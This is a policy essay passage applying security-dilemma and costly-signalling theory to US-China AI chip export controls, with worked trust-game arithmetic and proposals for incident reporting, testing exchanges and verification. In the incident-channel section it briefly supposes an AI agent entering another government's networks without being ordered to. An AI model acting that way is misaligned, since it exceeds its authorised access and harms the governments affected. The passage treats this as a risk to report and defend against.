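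Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, shows how a peaceful state can wrongly conclude that another is aggressive. It knows its own arms are defensive and assumes everyone else knows this too, so it takes another state's objections as evidence of hostile plans. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said of any nation that felt threatened by it, "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." An American official who thinks only the Chinese army has reason to resent the chip controls is making the same inference, as is a Chinese official who thinks nobody could honestly fear China's AI.

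Even if states understood each other perfectly, some fears would remain. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state that is content now may want more later. In 2025, Chinese buyers of the H20 chip saw American policy change quickly.

### Attack, defence and AI chips

The security dilemma is much worse under some conditions than others, and Jervis identifies two that matter most. One is whether attack has the advantage over defence, meaning that it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to protect one's own.

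Whether attack or defence has the advantage affects arms races by changing how much a state must spend to keep up. Suppose one state spends an extra $100 million on its forces and its neighbour can restore its own security with $50 million. The first state then needs only $25 million to respond, and the race soon dies down. If each state instead has to spend 50% more than the other, spending rises from $100 million to $150 million to $225 million and keeps growing. An advantage for attack also makes a crisis more dangerous, because whoever strikes first is likely to win.

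Jervis's other condition is whether offensive and defensive measures look different. Forts cannot be used to invade, so a state that relies on them can protect itself without alarming its neighbours. But if peaceful states and aggressors buy the same weapons, nobody can tell them apart by their weapons. Jervis combines the two conditions into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
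|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive measures look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but states can often all be fairly safe |
| They look different | Aggression is possible, but other states get a warning | Doubly stable |

AI chips belong in the top row because the same chips can train a model to repair software or to break into it, and a customer can switch between these uses without buying new equipment. This is much of the American case for controlling sales to civilian companies. The controls are also ambiguous, because a rule that keeps chips from weapons designers also keeps them from commercial laboratories. Chinese observers therefore cannot tell from the rule alone which effect Washington wanted.

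It is hard to say whether AI favors attack or defense. If it exposes nuclear missiles to a first strike, as Qi Haotian fears, it favors attack. In computer security, attackers and defenders can use the same models to find flaws, and the advantage may depend on how quickly defenders install patches. Jervis was writing about armies and territory, so his categories fit AI only loosely.

How much security a state demands also matters. Only one country can achieve Jake Sullivan's aim of "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Jervis warns that security becomes competitive almost automatically once a state defines it to include leadership and economic interests as well as its territory. American officials who call technological leadership a national security imperative use such a definition, as do Chinese officials who list "development interests" alongside security.

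### Two models with opposite advice

*The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser 1997) describes Jervis's spiral model as an explanation of how states that seek only security can end up competing and damaging their relations. Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) contrasts it with a deterrence model, in which the danger comes from an aggressor who doubts that others will resist.

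| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| The other state's main motive | Fear | Ambition |
| Effect of firmness | Confirms its fear and provokes a response | Convinces it to stop |
| Effect of concessions | Calm it and invite concessions in return | Suggest weakness and invite new demands |
| Cost of applying the model wrongly | Encouraging an aggressor | Creating an enemy |

The usual examples are the years before 1914 for the spiral model and the 1930s for the deterrence model. Jervis did not think the spiral model was always right. He warned that people who understand the security dilemma well are more likely to mistake an aggressor for a frightened state, as British leaders did with Hitler.

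The two models often explain the same event equally well. When Beijing announced rare earth controls in October 2025, an American who favoured the deterrence model could say that China was testing how much it could get away with, while one who favoured the spiral model could say that it was protecting itself after new American restrictions. When both governments later suspended some measures, each could conclude that its own pressure had worked.

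Jervis suggests looking for actions that a purely defensive state would have no reason to take, such as buying far more weapons than it needs for protection. But he adds that states underestimate how much they threaten others, so they tend to think the other side has more weapons than it needs.

### When the other state really is hostile

Tang Shiping, a Chinese scholar of international relations, objects to calling every such rivalry a security dilemma. *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict* (Tang, 2010) reserves the term for conflicts in which neither side has malign intentions. Tang calls a state malign if it seeks power by deliberately threatening others. Tang accepts that relations between Washington and Moscow spiralled downwards from about 1944 to 1948, but denies that this was a security dilemma, because Stalin's Soviet Union was malign. Tang calls a conflict between two malign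 states a deadlock.

Tang also separates what a state wants (its motives) from how it plans to get it (its intentions). A state that wants only safety may still decide to conquer its neighbour as a buffer. Jervis would say that the security dilemma can drive a peaceful state to such expansion. Tang counts such a state as malign, because otherwise there would be no real difference between benign and malign states.

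Tang's definition makes it harder to say whether the contest over AI is a security dilemma. The study of Chinese military writing uses the term because of mutual anxiety, which is not enough under Tang's definition. Qi hesitates to use it because both countries want AI to shift the balance in their favour. In Tang's view, though, benign states also want power, so this alone would not make either country malign.

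Unlike Tang, who defines the security dilemma by the facts, Booth and Wheeler define it by a decision-maker's doubt about whether another state is a threat. For them, the dilemma ends when a government decides that the other state is definitely a threat, even if the government is mistaken. An American official who was wrongly convinced that China was hostile would no longer face a dilemma in their sense, but the two countries could still be in one in Tang's sense.

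The strict definition is a useful warning that reassurance cannot stop every spiral. But applying it requires knowing the other side's intentions, which is what the two governments are unsure about. Tang suggests that a state can learn the other's intentions by watching how it treats third countries, or by showing goodwill and seeing how the other responds.

Tang also rejects one of the two variables in Jervis's table, the balance between attack and defence, which he calls a "theoretical hoax". Other scholars still use it. The dispute matters less for AI chips than it might seem, because their peaceful uses are hard to tell from threatening ones whether attack or defence has the advantage.

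### How much trust cooperation needs

A simple game shows how two peaceful states can fail to cooperate. It simplifies one that the political scientist Andrew Kydd used to study trust between states. Each side either cooperates, for example by keeping to a limit on weapons, or defects by ignoring the limit. Each side may be a security seeker, which would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner, or an exploiter, which would rather take advantage of one. Neither side can tell which type it faces.

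The payoffs for a security seeker are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **It cooperates** | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| **It defects** | T = 3 | P = 2 |

A security seeker does best when both sides cooperate (R) and worst when it cooperates while the other side defects (S). An exploiter has the same payoffs, except that it gets more from defecting while the other side cooperates (T, say 5) than from mutual cooperation, so it does better by defecting whatever the other side does.

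Let *t* be a security seeker's trust, meaning the probability it gives to the other side being a security seeker too. Assume for now that other security seekers will cooperate. Its average payoff from cooperating is then *t*R + (1 − *t*)S, and its average payoff from defecting is *t*T + (1 − *t*)P. Cooperation is at least as good when

*t*(R − T) ≥ (1 − *t*)(P − S),

which rearranges to

*t* ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

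Here P − S is what a state loses by trusting an exploiter, and R − T is what it gains by cooperating with an honest partner. With these numbers the threshold is 2 / (2 + 1), or 2/3. A state with *t* at 0.6 thinks the other side is probably peaceful but will still defect. If both states are security seekers with this level of trust, they both defect and get 2 each instead of 4.

Jervis's advice for encouraging cooperation amounts to changing these payoffs. A state can make betrayal less harmful to the victim (raise S), make cheating less rewarding (lower T), increase the benefits of cooperation (raise R) or make a breakdown more harmful (lower P). Changing any one of these payoffs by one point lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. Inspections help because they limit the damage from cheating. Splitting a large bargain into small steps also helps, because a state that cooperates first then risks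 little at each step.

Making a breakdown more damaging can turn an effort to build trust into a contest over who gives way first. Jervis warns that if a breakdown becomes the worst outcome for both sides, each can threaten to cause one unless the other yields.

The assumption that every security seeker will cooperate is optimistic, because the other side has doubts too. Suppose that trust is 0.75 but only 80% of security seekers are confident enough to cooperate. The chance that the other side cooperates is then 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6, which is below the threshold. Each side therefore has to reassure the other.

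### What makes a signal believable

Suppose that a state starts with trust of 0.4, too low to cooperate. It then sees the other side do something that 90% of security seekers would do but only 20% of exploiters. Its new level of trust is the share of all such signals that come from security seekers:

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75.

Trust has now passed 2/3, so the state cooperates. If 90% of each type sent the signal, the state would learn nothing from it, because trust would stay at its original 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.54) = 0.4.

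The strength of a signal depends on the ratio between the two rates. If trust starts at 0.4, a signal must be at least three times as likely to come from a security seeker as from an exploiter for trust to reach the threshold. A more suspicious state needs a higher ratio. If trust starts at 0.1, the signal above raises it only to 1/3. A second, equally informative signal would raise it to about 0.69, but only if an exploiter who faked the first was no more likely than other exploiters to fake the second, which is an optimistic assumption.

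A missing signal is also informative. If the other side had the chance to send the first signal and didn't, trust would fall from 0.4 to about 0.08. A government that proposes a gesture nearly every peaceful state would make gives the other side a chance to reassure it, but also makes a refusal much more damaging to trust.

Scholars call a signal "costly" if dishonest states would lose too much by imitating it. The term can mislead, because a signal can require a large sacrifice and still reveal nothing. In the game, an exploiter who wins the other side's trust gains 3 (from 2 to 5), while a security seeker gains 2 (from 2 to 4). If a gesture lowers either sender's payoff by 2.5, the exploiter will make it and the security seeker won't. For the signal to separate them fully, the exploiter must lose more than 3 by sending it and the security seeker less than 2. Yoder (2026) makes the general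 point in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a signal is credible because of what a hypothetical dishonest sender would lose by sending it, whether or not an honest sender loses anything.

A state therefore sends a good signal by giving up something useful mainly for exploitation. If it scraps its landing craft, for example, it loses a great deal if it plans to invade its neighbour and little if it does not.

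Washington's decision to resume H20 sales reassured few Chinese analysts, partly because it was weak evidence that American aims were limited. A government with limited aims might have allowed the sales, but so might one that wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent, as Howard Lutnick said he did.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* classifies signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. The examples in the table apply this classification to arms control.

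| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Destroying missiles |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes; keeping the promise recovers some of it | Building a joint facility that is useful only while the agreement lasts |
| Instalment costs | Over time | No | Committing to fund inspectors every year |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes; keeping the promise avoids it | Accepting a penalty for breaking a treaty |

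Tied hands are the most attractive of these for an honest state, because it never has to pay.

### Why reassurance is harder than making threats

Yoder argues that it is easier for a state to show that it will fight than to show that it is peaceful. Building up its forces to look determined also makes it stronger, while reducing them to look peaceful makes it more vulnerable, perhaps to a third country outside the dispute. Even states that really are peaceful may therefore avoid the most convincing signals, which lets exploiters pass as peaceful by sending weak ones.

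Leaders also find it hard to make peaceful promises binding. A president may lose much less support at home for withdrawing a promised concession than for backing down from a threat, because voters often dislike concessions to a rival. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish broken assurances at all. An American promise to relax chip controls would have this weakness if most of Congress wanted the president to break it.

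Changes in power also make reassurance harder. A weak state has good reason to behave well whatever its aims, because a stronger one could punish it, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what it will do once it is strong. Yoder uses this to explain why American observers learned so little from China's cooperation in the early 2000s.

The same reasoning applies to the United States if AI is about to make it much more powerful. If tighter controls widen America's lead as much as Dario Amodei expects, Washington will be the rising power from Beijing's point of view, and its restraint today will be a poor guide to how it will act with a larger lead.

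Observers may also be unable to tell which issue a signal is about, a problem Yoder compares to an equation with two unknowns. China may want control of the South China Sea for its natural resources or for military reasons, and Washington cares far more about the reason than about the claim itself. Chinese readers of a chip rule face a similar problem, since the rule might be about weapons, markets or a bargain over rare earths. A state that intends to exploit the other side has an incentive to name whichever motive worries that side least.

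Yoder argues that reassurance is possible only under certain conditions. The receiving state must be unsure of the sender's aims, because a state that has made up its mind will not learn from a signal. The sender's aims must not conflict too sharply with the receiver's, or the sender would rather pursue those aims at once than reassure. The receiver must also be able to protect itself in a way that hurts the sender, since otherwise the sender has no reason to reassure it. The chip dispute fairly clearly meets the last condition, because each side can restrict exports that the other needs. It is less certain that the dispute meets the first, because many people in both capitals speak as if they already know the other side's aims.

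Yoder's argument that reassurance is difficult rests mainly on signals that other scholars have already identified, and better ones may yet be found. Yoder doesn't consider reassurance hopeless, and describes two ways to make a rising state's signals more informative. The declining state can maintain a modest level of containment however the rising state behaves, so that a hostile state gains less by pretending to be benign. It can also withdraw from a region and see what the rising state does with its new freedom.

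### What experiments have found

The calculation above assumes that everyone agrees on how likely an exploiter is to send a given signal. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) tested whether people interpret costly signals in the same way, using two survey experiments with the American public set in the context of the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The respondents who had needed the least reassurance changed their minds most, so costly signals drove opinion further apart.

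The trust game can show how this happens. Suppose one person starts with trust of 0.6 and another with 0.2. If both think that 90% of security seekers and 20% of exploiters would send a signal, seeing it raises their trust to 0.87 and 0.53, and the gap between them narrows from 0.40 to 0.34. But if the suspicious person thinks 60% of exploiters would send it, because it looks like a trick, that person's trust rises only to 0.27 and the gap widens to 0.60. The signal then mostly reassures the person who was already more trusting, although reassuring the suspicious one mattered more.

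Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, used parallel survey experiments in China and the United States to test the common suggestion that people should try to see a dispute from the other side's perspective. They found evidence in both publics of the thinking that drives a security dilemma, in which people see their own country's actions as defensive and fail to realise how the other side perceives those actions. Asking participants to take the other side's perspective helped less than scholars had expected, and it could backfire when participants felt their country's identity or goals were threatened.

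That result may arise because people who try to imagine Beijing's or Washington's point of view have to guess what it contains, and may imagine hostile plans. Butterfield thought that leaders failed because they could not enter into the other side's fear, but the experiment suggests that trying to do so isn't always enough.

Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also warns that perspective-taking can amplify conflict. Abbe says American observers tend to be egocentric, while Chinese observers tend to see the relationship as adversarial. Abbe still considers perspective-taking necessary, but only as one of several ways to help American officials anticipate Chinese decisions.

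Officials negotiate agreements, and they know more than the public and have advisers, but those advisers may not correct a leader's first impression. In a large experiment that Kertzer describes, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less after receiving new information. The experiment was about willingness to fight, so it doesn't directly show that groups are slow to recognise peaceful aims.

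People have also played reassurance games in the laboratory, where they cooperated significantly less often than the theory predicts. The chances of reassurance depended heavily on how much trust there was at the start. Governments might find reassurance harder still, because they have ministries, rival parties and decades of grievances to deal with.

### Threats that have to end

Assurances matter even when one state is coercing another with threats. Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes general reassurance, in which states come to see each other as less threatening, from "coercive assurance", which it summarises as "if you comply, I will not harm you." A state that gives coercive assurance openly intends to threaten, and only has to convince the target that the threat depends on the target's conduct.

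Suppose that complying with a demand would cost the target *k*, and that the threatened punishment would cost it *p*. The target thinks it will suffer the punishment with probability *d* if it defies the demand and *a* if it complies. Complying is better if *k* + *ap* is less than *dp*, or

*k* < (*d* − *a*)*p*.

If the target expects the punishment either way, *d* equals *a*, the right-hand side is zero, and even a terrible threat has no effect.

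Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, describes an assurance dilemma, in which what a state does to make its threat more credible can make its promise to stop less credible. If *p* is 10, *k* is 4, *d* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.2, defying the demand adds 6 to the target's expected punishment. This is more than *k*, so the target complies. The coercing state then passes new laws and recruits allies to show it is serious. The target raises its estimate of *d* to 0.9, but it also doubts that anyone could reverse all these measures, and raises its estimate of *a* to 0.6. Defiance now adds only 3, which is less than *k*, so the target refuses.

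This may be one reason powerful states are surprisingly bad at coercion. They succeed only about a third of the time, according to Brown University's summary of *The Art of Coercion*, a book that examines attempts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from obtaining nuclear weapons. Power can make the problem worse. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that greater power helps a state make credible threats, but the credibility of its assurances also depends on a reputation for restraint.

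Most American chip controls are not coercion in this sense. The October 2022 rule was meant to keep chips from China, and it did not offer to restore sales if Beijing changed its conduct. A government that only wants to deny another country a technology doesn't need to give an assurance. But it also can't expect the controls to win concessions, because the other country gains nothing by conceding.

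The 2025 restrictions on chip-design software were conditional, since Washington lifted them once Beijing agreed to license rare earth magnets again. Beijing's warnings of countermeasures "if Washington persists" are also conditional. The rule on remote access probably hurt Washington's reputation for restraint. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and a government that believes this has less reason to make concessions in return for the next American promise.

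## Which assurances about AI controls could be credible

An assurance about the chip controls can calm Beijing only if fear partly drives the dispute. If the two countries were simply competing for the best AI, they could bargain over it, but neither would gain much by explaining its intentions.

### Do chip controls fit a security dilemma?

Chips have the ambiguity that produces a security dilemma, and the models that run on them add to it. Hickey (2024) explains in *The GPT Dilemma* that general-purpose models make it cheaper to adapt civilian AI for military use, which makes it harder to tell why another state is developing such models.

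Assurances about military use could not settle the whole dispute, because part of Washington's aim is to stay ahead. Even if China could prove that its army would never use a particular chip, an American official who wanted the largest possible lead would still block its sale. China, for its part, wants to replace foreign suppliers and, in Qi Haotian's view, to use AI to shift the military balance. The dispute is therefore best described as a real contest for leadership, and both sides' fears about the winner make it more dangerous.

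Assurances can reduce those fears without ending the competition over AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers an extreme case in which AI gives the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to impose its will on every rival indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that this is possible, but think other governments might fear it enough to attack first. They define restraint as choosing not to threaten another country's survival despite having the power to do so. The United States could promise restraint and still try to keep its lead.

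A partial assurance might be enough. To fear the worst, Beijing has to believe that an AI advantage large enough to destroy China is possible, that the United States will get it, and that Washington would use it that way. Suppose, for illustration, that Beijing gives each step a one in two chance if the previous ones come true. The overall chance is one in eight, and an assurance that halves the chance of the last step cuts it to one in sixteen. The assurance also only has to last until the time when Beijing expects to have caught up.

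Assurances are hard to make credible because a government makes the promise before it gains the advantage and has to keep it afterwards. If breaking the promise would then be worth 100 to a hostile government, having already spent 10 on inspectors would not deter it, because it can't recover that money by keeping its word. If it had instead left a deposit of 10 that it would forfeit, it would still gain 90 by breaking the promise, so the deposit would have to exceed 100 to deter it. Breaking a promise about one class of chips might be worth only 5, and a deposit of 10 would then be enough. Credible assurances about AI are therefore likely to be narrow.

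*Decoding Intentions*, a brief by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives examples of each of Quek's four kinds of costly signal. A government can tie its hands with a public commitment to test models, sink costs into testing facilities, pay in instalments for tools that account for chips in data centres, or invest in more interpretable models and recover some of the cost later. Patell and Guest consider sunk and instalment costs poor signals of restraint when a huge advantage is at stake, because a hostile state would gladly pay them to avoid an attack while it pulled ahead. Building a testing facility also reveals little about a government's intentions, because both honest and hostile governments would find one useful.

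| Measure | Chinese suspicion it answers | Cost to a state with hostile aims | Who could observe it | How easily a government could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written limits and exit conditions | The controls will keep growing | Moderate: less freedom to add restrictions | Everyone | Easily, by a new rule |
| Incident channel with thresholds | Talk of shared danger is a cover | Low to join, higher to use honestly | Mostly the two governments | Very easily, by not reporting |
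| Testing methods and low-risk research | Safety is a pretext | Low | Engineers on both sides | It could stop, but not take back what it shared |
| Limits on military AI | Washington wants military dominance | High if they restrict attack | Depends on the weapon | Quickly for software, slowly for hardware |
| Verification without chip tracking | Checks are surveillance or a remote off-switch | High if the checks work | Inspectors from both sides | Easily, but the other side would notice |
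| Admission to the institute network | The institutes are a Western bloc | Low | Everyone | Easily, with some embarrassment |

### Written limits and exit conditions

Washington could publish, for each control, the danger it addresses, a technical limit, a review date and the conditions for lifting it. This would answer the complaint that the "small yard" keeps growing, and it would provide the definition of success that Jake Sullivan says American policy needs. Washington would lose the freedom to restrict new products whenever Chinese companies caught up, which would matter little to a government that feared only Chinese weapons but more to one that wanted to hold back Chinese industry in general.

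BIS could abolish a written limit on its controls as quickly as it introduced its rule on remote access. An expiry date would be a somewhat stronger assurance, because officials would have to act, and give reasons, to keep a control in place. A law would be stronger still, but Congress is trying to tighten the controls and might write the wrong limits into it.

An exit condition has to be something that China can do and Washington can check. A demand that China stop using AI for military purposes fails this test, because no inspector could confirm it. BIS's handling of its Unverified List in 2022 suggests a better model. The list names foreign companies whose use of American goods BIS has been unable to check. That October, BIS warned that it would move companies to the much stricter Entity List if their governments kept blocking inspections. China's commerce ministry then allowed visits,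 and in December BIS took about two dozen Chinese organisations off the Unverified List. BIS probably weakened the message by putting dozens of others on the Entity List the same week, but the condition was narrow, the companies could meet it, and BIS kept its word.

BIS could publish similar conditions for leaving the Entity List. Removal from such lists was the main request of Graylin and colleagues' Chinese contacts. Removal alone would not free any advanced chips for export, because the China-wide limits would remain.

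### An incident channel with thresholds

The planned incident channel still has no public definition of an incident. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical fault as an attack. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that a good reporting standard would specify the type and size of incident, the information to share and who should receive it.

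Washington and Beijing could start by agreeing to notify each other of three kinds of incident. One is an AI agent from either country entering the other's government networks without being ordered to. Another is the theft of a model that had failed a safety test. The third is an AI fault in a military system close to the other side's forces. Each kind would need a deadline for notification, perhaps 24 hours after the government learns of the incident, and companies would need to be required to tell their government. China has experience with incident reporting rules. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that all three Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of incident reporting.

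The proposed AI incident alert channel would not address the charge that US controls are meant to contain China. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Washington kept chip controls out of its proposal. That may help the channel survive, because a dispute over chips need not close it. The channel also requires less trust than most cooperation. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see room for agreed communication procedures on cybersecurity and crises, even between rivals.

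Joining an incident-reporting channel is weak evidence of good intentions, because a hostile government could easily join and might even use the channel to pass off an attack as an accident. Reporting an embarrassing failure before the other side notices it is stronger evidence, because a hostile or merely secretive government would want to keep the failure secret. Few outsiders would see the messages, but whenever an incident became public, each government would know whether the other had warned it.

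Either side can also stop answering. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis. Routine test messages would be an easy way to start, and an unanswered one would be an early warning that the channel wasn't working.

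### Testing methods and low-risk research

EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reports that the two governments also plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, recommends starting with such exchanges, for example on how to organise a "red team", a group that tries to make a model misbehave. He would bar both sides from explaining how they prompt models to reveal sensitive data, and from sharing the specialist biological knowledge used in some of those prompts.

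Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious about testing. They think rivals could more easily cooperate on verification research and shared protocols than on evaluations or shared infrastructure. One danger, according to RAND, is that a test of a model's hacking ability could also help train it to hack. Even interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, has led to more efficient designs, which especially help developers who are short of chips. The two positions are compatible if engineers share their procedures but keep their test questions private. For example, they could compare how long they let an agent run or how they tell whether a model has recognised that it is being tested.

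The United States has helped a rival with safety before. Permissive action links (PALs) are locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s because both countries would benefit from preventing an accident and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

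RAND adds that earlier contact between experts made this cooperation possible, and that the lack of such contact impeded similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it could control them better. Similarly, an army may use a more reliable AI system sooner and for more dangerous tasks. This is a good reason to begin cooperation on AI with accident reports and testing procedures, and to leave out techniques that make models more dependable in combat.

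Exchanges of safety procedures would only modestly reduce the suspicion that American talk of safety is a pretext, since even a hostile state could share a few procedures at little risk. But engineers on both sides could test the methods themselves, and no later US president could take the knowledge back.

The main American obstacles are legal and commercial. BAAI, a member of CnAISDA, is on the Entity List, so BIS would need to say clearly which safety work with it is allowed. The Biden administration set a precedent by creating exemptions for American companies to work with Chinese organisations on standards, as Siddiqui and colleagues note. Access to the models is much less likely. Semafor cites a New York Times report that Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model.

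### Limits on military AI

Reciprocal military limits would answer China's suspicion that the United States wants to use AI for military dominance. They would be most convincing if they removed capabilities useful mainly for attack, as did the cuts Mikhail Gorbachev announced in December 1988. His *Speech to the United Nations, 1988* (Gorbachev, 1988) committed the Soviet Union to cutting its forces by 500,000 people within two years without asking for anything in return. It would also withdraw and disband six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and pull out landing and river-crossing units. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, this would remove more than 40% of Soviet tank divisions in eastern Europe. Moscow also promised to let foreign observers and journalists watch the withdrawal, according to the Los Angeles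 Times' *The World* (1988).

Even so, many Americans doubted Gorbachev. A Pentagon analyst welcomed the six divisions but called them "a wart on a pickle" in the Los Angeles Times (1988). Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* pointed out that the Soviet Union had about 5.1 million troops, was running short of recruits anyway, and might simply disband construction brigades. The doubters had some evidence in an assessment in the online archive of RRCHNM, a history centre at George Mason University, which found that the Soviets were adding artillery to the remaining divisions. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that the incoming Bush administration was reluctant to meet Gorbachev even halfway.

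The longer text of the speech, *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*, also includes military cuts along the Chinese border. Beijing had named the Soviet build-up there as one of the obstacles to normal relations. The two countries restored normal relations in May 1989, though the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and Vietnam's promised withdrawal from Cambodia also contributed. The episode is still good evidence that visible military restraint can influence Chinese leaders.

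Little in AI is as hard to replace as a tank division. A government can delete military software and restore it from a copy within minutes. Patell and Guest discuss training American models to respect other countries' sovereignty, but acknowledge that the training is unreliable and that anyone with the model's weights can cheaply undo it. Negotiators would probably do better to limit the physical weapons that AI controls, such as autonomous drones near a disputed coast.

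States could also ban particular acts, such as AI-run intrusions into nuclear command networks. A state planning a first strike would lose far more by keeping to this ban than a state that wanted only to deter an attack. The victim might detect a violation but could struggle to prove who was responsible. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, reviewed attempts at arms control since ancient times and listed reasons why states limit a weapon, such as excessive civilian casualties and inhumane injuries. Those reasons apply to some uses of AI more than to the technology as a whole, which also favours narrow bans.

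The November 2024 US-Chinese statement on human control of nuclear weapons is a weak signal, but a starting point. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) argues for managing AI's risks in nuclear command by other means as well as human control. The two governments could extend the statement to software that warns of incoming missiles, because a person with ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate is a weak safeguard if they have only a faulty program to rely on.

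### Verification without chip tracking

A chip that reports its location eases American fears of smuggling but increases Chinese fears of surveillance. Inspectors could instead check what a developer did with its chips. During training, the developer would save its data, its code and, at regular intervals, a copy of the model. It would then give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record, so they would notice if it later changed one. The inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stages of the training on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results matched, allowing for rounding errors.

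Inspectors could rerun a random sample of training stages instead of all of them. If a developer faked a share *f* of the stages and inspectors checked *n*, the chance of missing every fake would be about (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 5% of the stages faked and 60 checked, that is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Inspectors would need to see some training records, but they would not need to know where every chip in the country is.

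Bucknall and colleagues list audits of this kind and ways to confirm how much computing power a training run used as possible subjects for joint research. The methods are still immature. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that special hardware for enforcing limits on AI could take "several years" to develop.

Patell and Guest point out that a worried government has to believe both that the advanced systems it knows about are safe for it and that there are no others. An audit can support the first claim but not the second. To rule out secret systems, inspectors would have to account for large amounts of computing power across a country, which comes close to the tracking that China rejects. Satellites could help, because the biggest data centres need conspicuous power and cooling equipment, but smaller sites might escape notice. Verification without chip tracking could therefore support an agreement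 about known models, but it would be a poor basis for a cap on all AI development.

Inspections would have to be reciprocal to answer the Chinese charge of surveillance, and narrow enough for both militaries to accept. The Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, allowed only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre could similarly bring only a fixed set of instruments, although they might still learn something about its security.

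Developing verification tools together would give both sides more reason to trust them. American and Soviet scientists did this for nuclear tests during the Cold War, in the Joint Verification Experiment, and their work helped later arms control. One side could still hide a flaw in the tools to cheat later, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find such flaws. A state that planned to break an agreement would lose a lot by accepting checks that worked. It could expel the inspectors, but that would warn the other side.

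### Admission to the institute network

RAND reported in January 2025 that the American AI safety institute originally wanted its international network to get good safety practices adopted as widely as possible. That is difficult without China. Inviting CnAISDA would directly answer the suspicion that the network is a Western bloc. It could join as an observer first.

The invitation would be public, but it would reveal little about a government's intentions. A government that wanted an exclusive group to set the world's standards would lose some control over the agenda, but it could still settle anything important elsewhere with its allies. A joint test would be more persuasive. The network has already run a pilot test with two testing tools, Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot. CnAISDA's members could run the same tests in Chinese and compare results with the network.

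The other members would have to agree, and some might object to meeting with BAAI while it is on the Entity List. CnAISDA would also need to show that its members can represent the developers whose models they test. Joint tests would probably have to leave out political content, because the governments will not agree on it. Each country could still publish its own tests of censorship.

### Objections and replies

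Many Americans expect China to accept any concession and give nothing in return. FDD predicts that Beijing will "pocket any export control relaxation" while Chinese companies stockpile American parts and copy what they can. Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that even an AI dialogue would probably involve the theft of intellectual property.

A 2015 cyber agreement supports part of this view. That September, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by computer to benefit its companies. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with such thefts the year before and was threatening sanctions. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported a large fall in break-ins by Chinese groups, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, so the charges or a reorganisation of the Chinese military may explain it better than the promise.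 By late 2018 American officials were saying that China was breaking the agreement. The promise seems to have held for three years at most, even though it was narrow, companies could see violations in their own networks, and the United States had backed it with a threat.

The United States should therefore avoid making concessions in advance in return for a long-term promise. Most of the six measures don't require the United States to release any chips, and it can take them in small steps and stop if China doesn't respond. Singer rejects any deal that trades chips for safety commitments but still supports talks on extreme risks. Patell and Guest add that restraint is in the United States' own interest, because it would suffer terribly in a war with a near-equal even if it won.

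Chinese readers might also see a concession as a trap, as many did when Washington approved H20 chip sales to China. FDD reports that Chinese state guidance and media warned companies afterward not to rely on American chips. Removing a company from the Entity List once it meets published conditions would be harder to interpret as an attempt to create dependence.

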